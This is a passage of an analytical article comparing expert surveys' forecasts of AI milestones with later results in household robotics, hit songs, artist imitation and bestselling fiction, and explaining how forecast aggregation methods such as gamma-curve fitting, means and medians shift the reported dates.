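| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |

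The success rate more than tripled in a year, and easier chores don't explain the rise. In its makers' own tests, the 2026 runner-up, built by He and colleagues, completed 38.1% of attempts at the original 50 chores under the tighter time limit. The 2025 winner completed 11.2% in comparable tests.

Consistency is now a large part of the problem. The runner-up succeeded in about 41% of attempts overall. When He and colleagues took the best result for each starting situation from all their past runs, the figure rose to 79.5%, so the system had completed most of the chores at some point, but not reliably. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4% full success on the public test cases, with at least one success on 88 of the 100 chores. An official entry using the same method scored 32.0% on hidden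 cases, and some of the gap may come from tuning to the public cases or from later improvements.

General-purpose AI models can also control the robot. Larchenko and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tools for looking and moving, let it practice, and used it for 14 chores on which their trained robot model was weak. Astra's average Q-score on these chores was 0.639, against 0.108 for the robot model. The comparison favors Astra because the team picked chores on which it had done better in trials. In a broader test by SenseNova, cited by He and colleagues, Astra completed 37% of all 100 chores with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per chore, while the human demonstrations lasted about six minutes.

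A rough calculation shows how far this is from the robot in the Manifold question. The winner's failure rate fell from 88% to 52% in a year, a factor of 1.7. At the same pace, falling by another factor of ten, to 5%, would take about four and a half years, until spring 2031. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the Manifold robot needs to do only five chores and gets more time for each. But it has to work in real homes, where skills shown in simulation may not carry over. Near-even odds for 2030 seem reasonable on this evidence.

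### Real objects and real homes

Tests on physical robots are smaller and mostly use easier tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested a robot on 12 tabletop tasks, including storage, food preparation and tool use, in five household settings. The robot succeeded in 58% of 240 trials, compared with 27% for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. In a separate test, the robot made pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. When it failed at one step with the filter, retrying worked in 14 of 100 cases. With an added component that used the history of the failed attempt, it recovered in 94 of 100. At a second filter step, the component raised the number of recoveries from 8 to 82. Such recovery matters in a home because no engineer is there to reset the scene.

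Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for six chores and rated how close each is to everyday use:

| Chore | Epoch AI's rating | What robots have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use with the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put items away and made beds in homes outside the training data | Reliable success on the first try |
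| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded and started a dishwasher; wiped counters | One robot that does the whole job; small cutlery in the best dishwasher demonstration |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Watered plants with a can, spilling some | Care with leaves; new plants and places |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, using the elevator | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
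| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Made a peanut butter sandwich and an omelet | Pasta and salad; learning new recipes from a few examples |

Robots are typically two to ten times slower than people at these chores, but this matters less when nobody is waiting for them to finish. Working in a new home, with different cupboards, appliances and dirt, is a bigger problem than speed. Laundry and tidying are the only chores for which Epoch AI found reasonable evidence that robots can handle unfamiliar homes and objects, and much of that evidence comes from the companies that build the robots.

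The experts in the UK and Japan hadn't expected such a gap between folding and cooking. They thought AI could take over 44% of the time spent on ironing and folding within ten years and 46% of the time spent on cooking, a tiny difference given how much they disagreed. Five years later, folding is among the most advanced household skills and cooking is the least advanced. Epoch AI points out that cooking leaves little room for error, because a robot that burns an onion can't undo the mistake the way it can refold a shirt. Part of the cooking forecast may still come true under the wide definition of automation, since software that plans meals or adjusts the heat also saves time, even if a person does all the chopping.

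## Songs and novels: forecasts and results

In 2016 the median respondent gave the same dates for an AI-made hit song as for a robot that outruns the fastest humans over 5 km, and put an AI-written bestselling novel twenty years later. Songs made largely with AI have since reached major charts in the United States and South Korea, so the hit-song milestone has probably been met. Survey respondents also forecast when AI would be able to imitate a particular musician. Whether AI has met that milestone or the bestseller one is disputed, mainly because nobody is known to have run the test that would settle either.

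### What the three questions ask for

For the hit song, AI has to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as a complete audio file. For the imitation task, AI has to produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a particular artist. Grace and colleagues' example is a song that "experienced listeners" can't tell from a new Taylor Swift song. (They use "expert listeners" in their short label for the task, which sounds stricter.) For the bestseller, AI has to write a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* best-seller list.

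The hit song and bestseller questions set a commercial standard, while the Taylor Swift question is about imitation. Most experiments measure whether people who don't know who wrote a work think it is good, which none of the three questions covers. A work can meet one of these standards and fail another. A dull song can chart because its singer is famous, a perfect imitation of Swift could resemble one of her weaker songs, and critics can love a story that nobody buys.

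The sales of one human-written novel show how loosely sales follow quality. In 2013 *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by an unknown Robert Galbraith, sold about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain in its first few months. Then a newspaper revealed that J. K. Rowling had written it, and within days it topped the bestseller lists. The text had not changed, so either the early sales understated the book's quality or Rowling's name inflated the later ones.

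A song may chart because of the singer's fame and still fail to meet the milestone, which requires it to be "good enough" to chart. Asterisk shortens the bestseller task to writing a novel "that becomes" a bestseller. This is harder, because a book by an unknown machine would also need a publisher, a publicity budget and willing readers.

The question is less clear about how much people may help. The audio requirement rules out a machine that writes a tune for a human to sing. But the question doesn't forbid a person from typing the instructions or picking the best of many attempts. It also lacks the phrase "without more input from humans", which the researchers put into the house-wiring question in 2023.

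### The forecasts

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives the 2016 median answers in the table, and the original paper by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues gives the 2016 aggregate dates. Asterisk lists the 2022 medians. The 2023 dates are aggregates, so they are not directly comparable with the column before them.

| Milestone | 2016 median answers (10 / 50 / 90%) | 2016 aggregate, 50% | 2022 median answer, 50% | 2023 aggregate, 50% |
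|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 5 / 10 / 20 years | 11.4 years (late 2027) | 2029 | By about 2030 |
| New song in a given artist's style | 5 / 10 / 20 years | 10.8 years (early 2027) | 2027 | By 2028 |
| Fiction good enough for the *New York Times* list | 10 / 30 / 50 years | 33 years (2049) | 2032 | About 2030 |

The bestseller forecast moved furthest. Zhang and colleagues put its 50% date at 2034 in their 2019 survey, compared with 2059 when they applied the same method to the 2016 answers. The 2016 question has three published dates, 2046, 2049 and 2059, which differ only in how researchers combined the answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models explains the shift between surveys. Their 2019 respondents were also more optimistic than the 2016 respondents about the Top 40 song.

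Another large shift followed the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts reports that the forecast time to a bestseller fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, moving the expected date to about 2030. That is seven years from 2023, so the 2022 aggregate must have been more than 14 years away, even though the median respondent that year said ten. The 2023 survey's wider range of conferences can't explain much of the change, because Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates given by authors from the original two conferences and by the others differed by less than half a year for all three creative tasks.

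In 2016, forecasts for the hit song depended heavily on how the question was framed. Respondents asked for years gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, but those asked for probabilities gave a median of only 27.5% for the same ten years. According to the Rethink Priorities post, the Taylor Swift song showed the opposite pattern, and people asked for probabilities gave slightly earlier forecasts. The 2016 answers are therefore weak evidence about which of the two song tasks the researchers thought was harder.

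By 2022 and 2023, experts expected AI to imitate a particular artist before it could write a hit song. This order makes sense if imitation is easier. A lab can train a model on everything Taylor Swift has released and measure how close its songs come to hers, whereas nobody knows a reliable way to write a hit.

### A song for the Top 40

Music generators such as Suno and Treblo turn a written description, with or without lyrics, into a finished recording that includes the singing. A user can generate dozens of versions and keep one. Producers often use a program called a stem separator to split the recording into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments, which lets them replace or add to each part. Once a song is released, an outsider may find it very hard to tell how much of it a person made.

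Four songs show what this has led to:

| Song | Chart | Position | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | Billboard Country Digital Song Sales, November 2025 | 1 | Unclear |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | Billboard Adult R&B Airplay, November 2025 | 30 | Lyrics |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | Billboard Hot 100, by August 2026 | 58 | Disputed; probably some added vocals |
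| "The Adult I Dreamed Of", MEOMURU | Melon Top 100, South Korea, November 2026 | 1 | Planning, writing and editing |

Breaking Rust's number-one song got the most attention in 2025 but is the weakest evidence of the four. The chart counts only paid downloads of country songs, which few people still buy, and about 3,000 sales were enough for first place. At $1.29 each, one person could have bought that many for about $4,000. Xania Monet's result is stronger evidence because radio stations had to choose to play the song. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, created Monet and writes the words, using Suno for the music and the voice.

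The "US Top 40" normally means the top 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio play and sales across all genres. "Rubberz" came closest to reaching the Top 40. According to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026), it had risen to number 58 by early August and was the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100. Euronews asked in the headline of *'Rubberz'* (2026) whether AI had created the song of the summer. Wexler (2026) had already given that title to a different AI-made song in June, in *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer*.

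The evidence about the origin of "Rubberz" is unusually good because a rival producer, Medasin, set out to trace it. He reproduced the vocal style with Treblo, got the software to repeat some of the song's lyrical themes, and pointed out that an audio snippet had Treblo's former name in its filename. Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper with an existing following, responded by posting the separate parts of the recording. Medasin then showed that a stem separator can easily produce such parts from a finished track. Treblo's own detector rated the song "very likely Treblo", and the company says the detector wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. Its co-founder also said that someone appeared to have used the model to find a sound that millions liked.

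The rapper describes it differently. In *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, Catlin (2026) quotes him admitting that he used AI but insisting that it had nothing to do with the recording process. Even Medasin thinks real vocals were layered over the AI-generated ones. If so, the released song isn't entirely AI-generated, though the added vocals may have done more to disguise its origin than to improve it.

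The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached number one on Melon, a large streaming service in South Korea, on November 13 and was still there a week later. The song came out in June and spread as background music for short videos. Two producers used Suno for the vocals, but people planned, wrote and edited the song. Its success shows that a mass audience will accept a synthetic singer, but is much weaker evidence that AI can compose a hit.

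AI has probably met the milestone. It requires only that a leading lab could produce a song good enough for the top 40 within a year, and a small company's software seems to have produced most of a song that reached number 58. Promotion and luck explain the gap between 58 and 40 more plausibly than quality does. A well-funded lab could also generate many songs, test them on listeners and keep the best.

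There are serious objections to counting this milestone as met. No AI-generated song is known to have entered the US Top 40, and the one that came closest carried a known rapper's name and probably his voice. Anyone who insists on a song made without human help can reasonably call the milestone unproven. The enormous number of failed AI songs seems a weaker objection. Tate (2026), in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, reports that tens of thousands of AI songs arrive on streaming platforms every day. Even 20,000 a day would be about 7 million a year, so one song at number 58 could look like luck. But almost all human songs fail too, and the milestone requires only one good enough song, not a high average.

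If the milestone has been met, the 2016 respondents forecast it well, since their median date for a 50% chance was mid-2026. The 2022 median of 2029 would be about three years too late, or more if a lab could have met it before "Rubberz" came out.

Charts will probably become less useful as evidence. In July 2026 the major record labels called for a worldwide ban on AI songs in the charts. A month later ARIA, Australia's recording industry association, decided to remove AI-generated tracks from its charts (Barnett, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*, 2026). A guest writer in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that such rules cover recordings and ignore AI-assisted writing. A person could still chart by singing a song that AI composed. That song wouldn't meet the survey's milestone, which requires the AI to produce the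 audio, and any song that did meet it would be ineligible for the chart. Where such rules apply, the absence of AI songs from a chart isn't evidence of what AI can or can't do.

### A new song by a particular artist

The voice was the easy part of imitating an artist with AI. In April 2023, before the last of the three surveys, an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI versions of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Millions of people heard it before platforms took it down. A person wrote and performed the song, and the software only changed how the singer sounded. In late 2025, many listeners mistook the singer on "I Run", by the British act Haven, for the R&B singer Jorja Smith. Its makers said they had used AI to transform one of their own voices. In both cases, people did at least part of what the milestone requires AI to do.

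Most listening tests measure whether people can tell AI music from human music in general, which is an easier question. In the best-known one, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries in November 2025. Participants heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and 97% failed to identify which. If passing meant labeling all three tracks correctly, 87.5% would fail by guessing at random. The higher failure rate suggests that something in these tracks, or in how people answered, pushed them towards the wrong label. Three tracks are also far too few to represent all AI music.

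*Echoes of Humanity* (2025), by Figueiredo and colleagues, used a better design. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one by a human and one from Suno, and had to pick out the AI song. They did little better than chance when the researchers paired songs at random, but were right about two times in three when the songs were similar. Small flaws in the sound or lyrics seem easier to notice when the listener doesn't have to allow for differences of genre.

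The Taylor Swift test is closer to the harder condition. Her fans have heard hundreds of her songs many times and would compare the new one with all of them. They know how she builds a bridge, which images she returns to and how she pronounces certain words. A result from ordinary listeners and unfamiliar artists may not apply to these fans.

A proper test would need unreleased songs by the real artist, so that fans couldn't recognize them. Suppose a fan hears 20 pairs, each with one real and one AI song, and picks the real one in each pair. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. The imitation would have failed if many fans scored that high, and succeeded if a large group averaged close to 10. No such test is known, perhaps mainly because the artist would have to supply 20 finished songs that nobody had heard. Labs also have legal reasons to avoid building a Taylor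 Swift imitator, and commercial generators try to block requests for named artists.

These obstacles don't make the task less feasible in the survey's sense. The milestone is disputed, but it seems more likely than not that a leading lab with a year and the full catalog could produce at least one song that would pass. The best reason for doubt is that listeners could pick out AI songs two times in three when the comparison was close, and those listeners weren't devoted fans of the artist. Later generators may have closed that gap, but this needs evidence.

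The difficulty of the task also depends on the artist. The question says "a particular artist" and gives Swift only as an example. On the most generous reading, a track that passes as new work by an anonymous maker of quiet piano music would count, and AI could almost certainly produce one already. Respondents who had Swift in mind were forecasting a much harder task.

### A bestselling novel

In early blind comparisons, experts rated AI fiction well below professional fiction. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues gave 10 creative-writing experts 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 from language models. The experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity, such as whether the ending feels earned. The *New Yorker* stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the AI stories, depending on the model. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), by Marco and colleagues, compared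 GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 titles and wrote a very short text for all 60. Critics and literary scholars made 5,400 assessments and rated Pron far higher.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a later experiment with a more complicated result. AI models and writers with graduate training each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 28 experts and 131 ordinary readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who had written them.

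When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favor the humans. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, training it further on those books alone. After this, the experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The median cost was $81 per author.

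For the bestseller milestone, ordinary readers matter more than experts because they buy most of the books. Their preferences were mixed even before the fine-tuning, and shifted towards AI after it. In an informal test in August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short stories on his blog, four by GPT-5 and four by published authors, including himself and Robin Hobb. Visitors also rated the AI stories slightly higher on average, and were poor at telling which stories were AI-written. The sample of stories was tiny and the readers chose to take part, but the human authors were strong.

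All of these texts are short. An 80,000-word novel is almost 180 times as long as a 450-word passage, and it has to maintain a consistent plot, develop its characters and keep a reader interested for ten hours. A model can write excellent paragraphs and still produce a novel that readers don't finish. No known blind test compares full-length AI novels with published bestsellers. The question also allows a short story, which would avoid the problem of length, but single short stories rarely appear on the bestseller list, so it is unclear how good one would have to be.

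Sales so far are of little help in judging whether AI can write a bestseller. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported on a romance author, writing as Coral Hart, who had used AI to produce more than 200 novels in a year. They sold about 50,000 copies in total, or roughly 250 each, while a place on the *Times* bestseller list usually takes several thousand sales in one week. But an author who publishes four books a week can't promote any of them properly, and the *Times* doesn't track e-books sold by only one retailer, which excludes many self-published romances. Rie Qudan's novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024. She estimates that about 5% of it came directly from a chatbot, mostly as the replies of a fictional chatbot in the story, although the novel is sometimes called an AI-written success.

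This milestone is also disputed, and it is the hardest of the three to judge. People who think it has been met can point out that the list includes many formulaic thrillers and romances, that fine-tuned AI already beats trained writers over a page, and that a lab would have a year to work on the rest. People who think it hasn't been met can answer that nobody has shown a machine sustaining that quality for 300 pages, and that the *Cuckoo's Calling* argument may explain the lack of a bestseller but isn't evidence that AI has written a good book. A blind trial with a few dozen complete novels would be cheap by the standards of AI research and far more informative than another comparison of single pages.

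Whichever side is right, the 2016 respondents would not have expected the argument so soon. Their median forecasts were a 10% chance that AI could write a bestseller by mid-2026 and a 50% chance by 2046.

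## How many answers become one curve with a long tail

The three dates for an AI-written bestseller, 2046, 2049 and 2059, all come from the same small set of answers from 2016. Researchers have to make several choices when they combine answers into an aggregate forecast, and each can move the dates. These choices also produce part of the long tail, so a date centuries away may result more from the method than from the experts' answers.

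### The published method

The first step is cleaning the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues changed "<20" to 20 and converted calendar years to numbers of years, so 2033 became 10. Besides the answers with falling probabilities, they excluded 568 incomplete answers, 95 without a numerical year and 21 without a numerical probability. In total, they removed at most 8% of the answers. They entered answers such as "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years. In 2022, they had replaced "never" with the latest year any other respondent gave.

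The second step is to draw a smooth curve for each person. Respondents' points rarely fall in the same years because of the two question framings, so researchers need full curves to compare all respondents in any given year.

They use the gamma distribution, which statisticians often apply to waiting times. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and has no latest date. Its cumulative probability after $t$ years is

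$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The curve has two adjustable numbers. The scale, $\theta$, stretches it in time, so doubling $\theta$ doubles every date. The shape, $k$, determines how lopsided it is. With a low $k$, much of the probability comes early and the rest trails off slowly, while a high $k$ gives something close to a symmetrical bell.

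For each person, a computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to her three year-probability pairs. If she gave probability $p_j$ for year $t_j$, it minimizes the sum of the squared gaps:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j)\bigr)^2$$

The third step is to average the curves of all $n$ respondents at every year:

$$M(t)=\frac{F_1(t)+F_2(t)+\dots+F_n(t)}{n}$$

This average is the probability you would assign if you adopted a randomly chosen respondent's forecast without knowing whose it was. Finally, the researchers find the years in which $M(t)$ reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. They report the 50% year as their headline result and use the other two as the ends of the bars in their charts.

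The charts of HLMI and FAOL also show a narrow band around the average curve. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues produced it by bootstrapping, which means they drew 10,000 new random samples from their respondents and recalculated the average for each one. The band shows how precisely they know the average, so it narrows as more people respond, even if their forecasts differ by a century.

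### An example with three experts

Suppose three experts each estimate how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI can do some task. Ana answers 5, 10 and 20 years, Ben answers 20, 50 and 100, and Carla answers "never" for all three.

Ana's best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of about 3.7 and a scale of about 3 years. It gives 12%, 48% and 92% at her three dates, compared with her answers of 10%, 50% and 90%. Ben's curve, with a shape of 2.9 and a scale of 19 years, is within half a percentage point of all his answers. Carla's curve can stay at zero over any relevant period.

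| Years from the survey | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean of the three | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 2% | 0% | 17% | 2% |
| 20 | 92% | 10% | 0% | 34% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 63% | 90% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

The mean and the median both reach 50% in year 50 but differ in most other ways. The mean reaches 10% between years 7 and 8, because Ana contributes nearly all of it. It then slows and levels off at two-thirds because Carla never adds anything, so it has no 75% or 90% date.

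The median in each year is the middle one of the three probabilities. Ben's is always the middle one, so the median curve is the same as his, with 10% in year 20 and 90% in year 100. Ana could move all her dates to next year, and Carla could change "never" to "in 300 years", without changing the median in the first 100 years.

Without Carla, the average of Ana's and Ben's answers reaches 50% between years 19 and 20, about thirty years sooner. Discarding "never" as an invalid answer would therefore make the group look far more optimistic than it is, which is a good reason to keep such answers.

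### Why averaging the years fails

Averaging the dates without using curves would let one person's answer determine the result. For the 50% question, the average of 10, 50 and 100,000,000 years is about 33 million years, and that figure comes almost entirely from the arbitrary number that stands for "never".

The real data have the same problem. Adamczewski lists the mean and median of the 2023 answers about HLMI under the fixed-probabilities framing. For a 90% chance, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 457,000. About 875 people answered in this framing, and four "never" answers, each counted as 100,000,000 years, would be enough to produce that mean. For a 50% chance, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310, so a few very large answers can distort the mean even without any "never" answers.

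A geometric mean, which multiplies the three dates and takes the cube root, reduces the distortion, but the result still depends too heavily on the number the researchers chose to stand for "never". For Ana, Ben and Carla it gives about 3,700 years, but it would have given about 800 if the researchers had entered "never" as one million years.

Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. Carla contributes 0% to the average for 2100 whether her curve starts to rise after 10,000 years or after 100 million. This explains why Grace and colleagues found that their 2023 results didn't depend on the exact number they used for "never". Any very large number gives nearly the same results, but leaving those respondents out would change them.

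### Where the long tail comes from

Part of the tail comes from the individual answers. Respondents can't give a date earlier than today, but they can give one as late as they like, so many leave more room on the late side. AI Impacts gives the 2016 medians for HLMI as 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. The first gap is 25 years and the second is 60. This is reasonable for a hard problem, since an unexpected obstacle can cause a delay of any length.

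The gamma curve always has a longer tail on the late side, even when the answers don't. For example, the median answers for the bestseller were 10, 30 and 50 years, and no gamma curve can reproduce that even spacing exactly.

A minority of late answers then stretches the average curve much further. If a share $w$ of respondents give almost no chance by a certain year, the mean for that year can't be much higher than $1-w$. In 2016, 27 people answered the bestseller question, so each could add at most 3.7 percentage points to the mean. If three of them had thought it would never happen, the mean would have stayed below 89%, and the forecast would have had no 90% date. A minority of early answers pulls the 10% date closer.

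A third source is extrapolation, which is easy to overlook because the published curves look equally well supported throughout. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give no probabilities beyond 50 years. The 2023 median answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. For a respondent who gave exactly these answers, the best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after about 150 years and 90% after more than 300, but she gave neither of those dates. Her three answers are consistent with expecting AI to take over the last jobs in the 2080s, and also with thinking that some jobs will always be beyond it.

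The curve must also reach 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues warn that this doesn't strictly match respondents' views, since some may believe a milestone will never be reached, and they advise readers to remember this when reading the far end of the curves.

This assumption can effectively erase a "never". Suppose Ben had answered 20 years, 50 years and "never", because he thinks there is a fair chance that the task is impossible. A gamma curve can pass through his first two points almost exactly and reach 90% after about 100 years, as before. By year 100,000,000 the curve is at 100%, while Ben's answer was 90%. The squared gap is only 0.01, and any gamma curve that reduced it would miss his first two answers badly. Ben's doubt about whether AI will ever do the task would therefore barely affect the aggregate forecast, whereas Carla's three "nevers" count in full.

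The method can lengthen the tail by adding late dates that respondents didn't give, when they gave low probabilities for the next 50 years. It can also shorten the tail by leaving out the doubts of people who write "never" only in the last box. Many respondents did consider very late dates possible, so the tail reflects real opinion, but its exact length is much less trustworthy.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

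Adamczewski tested each of these steps on the 2023 answers. His first objection is to the gamma curve. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two points of a forecast but usually not through three, as Ana's case shows. Fitting the curve therefore changes answers that the researchers know exactly, and they never explained why they chose this family of curves.

His second objection is to the squared gaps. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve showed 99.98%. The difference is only about 10 percentage points, but it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, which Adamczewski calculates as a factor of 777.

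A curve that is too high at the 90% answer can miss by at most 10 points, which adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares, while a bad miss at the 50% answer can add up to 0.25. As a result, when the curve can't match all three points, it often fits two of them closely and fits the 10% or the 90% answer poorly. In the examples examined, the poorly fitted point was never the 50% answer.

He recommends a different measure of error, called log loss:

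$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Bigl[p_j\ln F(t_j)+(1-p_j)\ln\bigl(1-F(t_j)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If someone says 90%, this penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches 100%, so the computer can't ignore her answer. He also tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass through all three points exactly. (Their full mathematical details are proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.)

Neither change made much difference to the aggregate forecast, even though squared error gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. Adamczewski admits that he doesn't fully understand why, and suggests that most of the fits were acceptable to begin with. His criticism therefore matters little for the aggregate 50% date, though it is serious for anyone studying individual forecasters.

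The choice between the mean and the median matters far more. For every question he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Carla. The median curve is also always steeper, which makes the group look more certain. The table compares his preferred curve with his results from the original method.

| Curve for 2023 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
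|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than in his recalculation.)

The year 2843 is the clearest example of a tail that nobody should take literally. Half of the respondents gave no estimates for dates after 2073. Among those who named years, 85% put their 90% date within 500 years. Yet a fifth of the averaged probability lies more than 800 years away, partly because of answers such as "never" and partly because the gamma curves extend far beyond the last point respondents gave.

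The combined curve looks much tidier, reaching 80% in 2103, but only part of the change comes from using the median. Adamczewski also merged two questions that people answer very differently, giving them equal weight. This comparison alone doesn't show how much each choice contributed.

He rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low", though he has high confidence in the flexible curves, which hardly change the result. He calls the mean a reasonable option and says he chose the median only because it is convenient. Taking the median of the probabilities in each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years at each probability. With an odd number of experts, for example, the median probability reaches 50% in the first year when more than half of the experts have reached 50%, which is also the median of the years in which they reach it.

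He also considered the geometric mean of odds, a method that many forecasting researchers recommend and that gives more weight to extreme predictions. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%. This extra weight is useful if the second expert has good reasons for such a low number, but it can badly distort the result if she is overconfident.

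This method doesn't work in practice on the survey data because many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% would make the group's probability zero. Researchers could replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result would then depend on where they set the limit. Adamczewski found that, for HLMI and FAOL, the geometric method gives roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean if every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%. He considers this too drastic, since the researchers asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

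Whether the median or the mean is better depends on what the reader wants to know. The median is closer to the view of a typical respondent and is less affected by a few careless answers. But someone planning for an unlikely early arrival would want to know about Ana, whose forecast is at least reflected in the mean. The mean has the same advantage for late dates in principle, but there it relies heavily on the invented parts of the curves.

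### Three dates for one bestseller

The date 2046 comes straight from the answers, without any curves. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for a 50% chance was 30 years, counted from 2016. Asterisk uses this date. That date leaves out everyone who answered in the fixed-years framing, who were less optimistic. Their median answers were 1% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 62.5% within 50. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% after 40 years, which would give a fourth date, 2056.

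Grace and colleagues obtained 2049 with the method described above. They averaged the 27 respondents' curves, from both framings, and the average reached 50% after 33 years. Their paper calls this number a "median", so it is easy to confuse with the 30-year figure. AI Impacts explains that "median" here means the point where the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

The date 2059 comes from Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2016 answers. They also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then used the median shape and the median scale to define the group's curve. They chose this method because earlier research had found it more accurate, and because it is simpler to compute and less sensitive to outliers. It departed from the plan they had registered before the survey, so they also ran the older method as a check.

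A drawback is that the median shape and median scale can come from different people. Suppose three respondents' curves have shapes of 2, 4 and 6 and scales of 30, 5 and 10 years. Their 50% dates are about 50, 18 and 57 years away. The median shape is 4, from the second person, and the median scale is 10 years, from the third. Together they give a 50% date about 37 years away, which isn't close to anyone's forecast. That is earlier than the median of the three dates, but other answers can produce a later one.

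For their 2019 question about human-level AI, Zhang and colleagues found that the old and new methods gave very similar 50% dates, though the new curve was steeper. So the ten-year gap for the bestseller shows how much the method can matter when the sample is small and the answers are widely scattered, but the method doesn't always matter this much. None of the three dates is wrong, but anyone who compares 2046 from one source with a later survey's date from another may think experts changed their minds when only the method changed.

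Of the three, 2049 was probably the most likely to spread, because it appears in the abstracts of both the 2017 paper and its 2018 journal version, *Viewpoint*. The World Economic Forum used it in the headline of a 2018 article, *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict*. The article leaves out the words "good enough", and the headline leaves out the probability. On the curve behind that date, there was a 50% chance that AI would still be unable to write such a book in 2049.

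## How wording and choice of respondents move the dates

Even when researchers combine answers in the same way, the date they get depends on how they ask the question and whom they ask. Wording usually matters more than the choice of respondents. In 2023, changing the format of the HLMI question moved the 50% date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years. The 50% dates given by roboticists and by other AI researchers differ by only a few years, as do those given by experts and by superforecasters.

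### Asking for years or for probabilities

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) among the 875 people who answered by giving years and 34 years away (2057) among the 837 who answered by giving probabilities. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, so the two groups are very unlikely to have held such different opinions beforehand. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that both formats combined had produced in 2022, so the format can't explain why forecasts moved closer between the two surveys.

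The 2016 answers differed in a similar way. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of HLMI gave a median of 40, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Forecasts of when AI could write a Top 40 song followed the same pattern.

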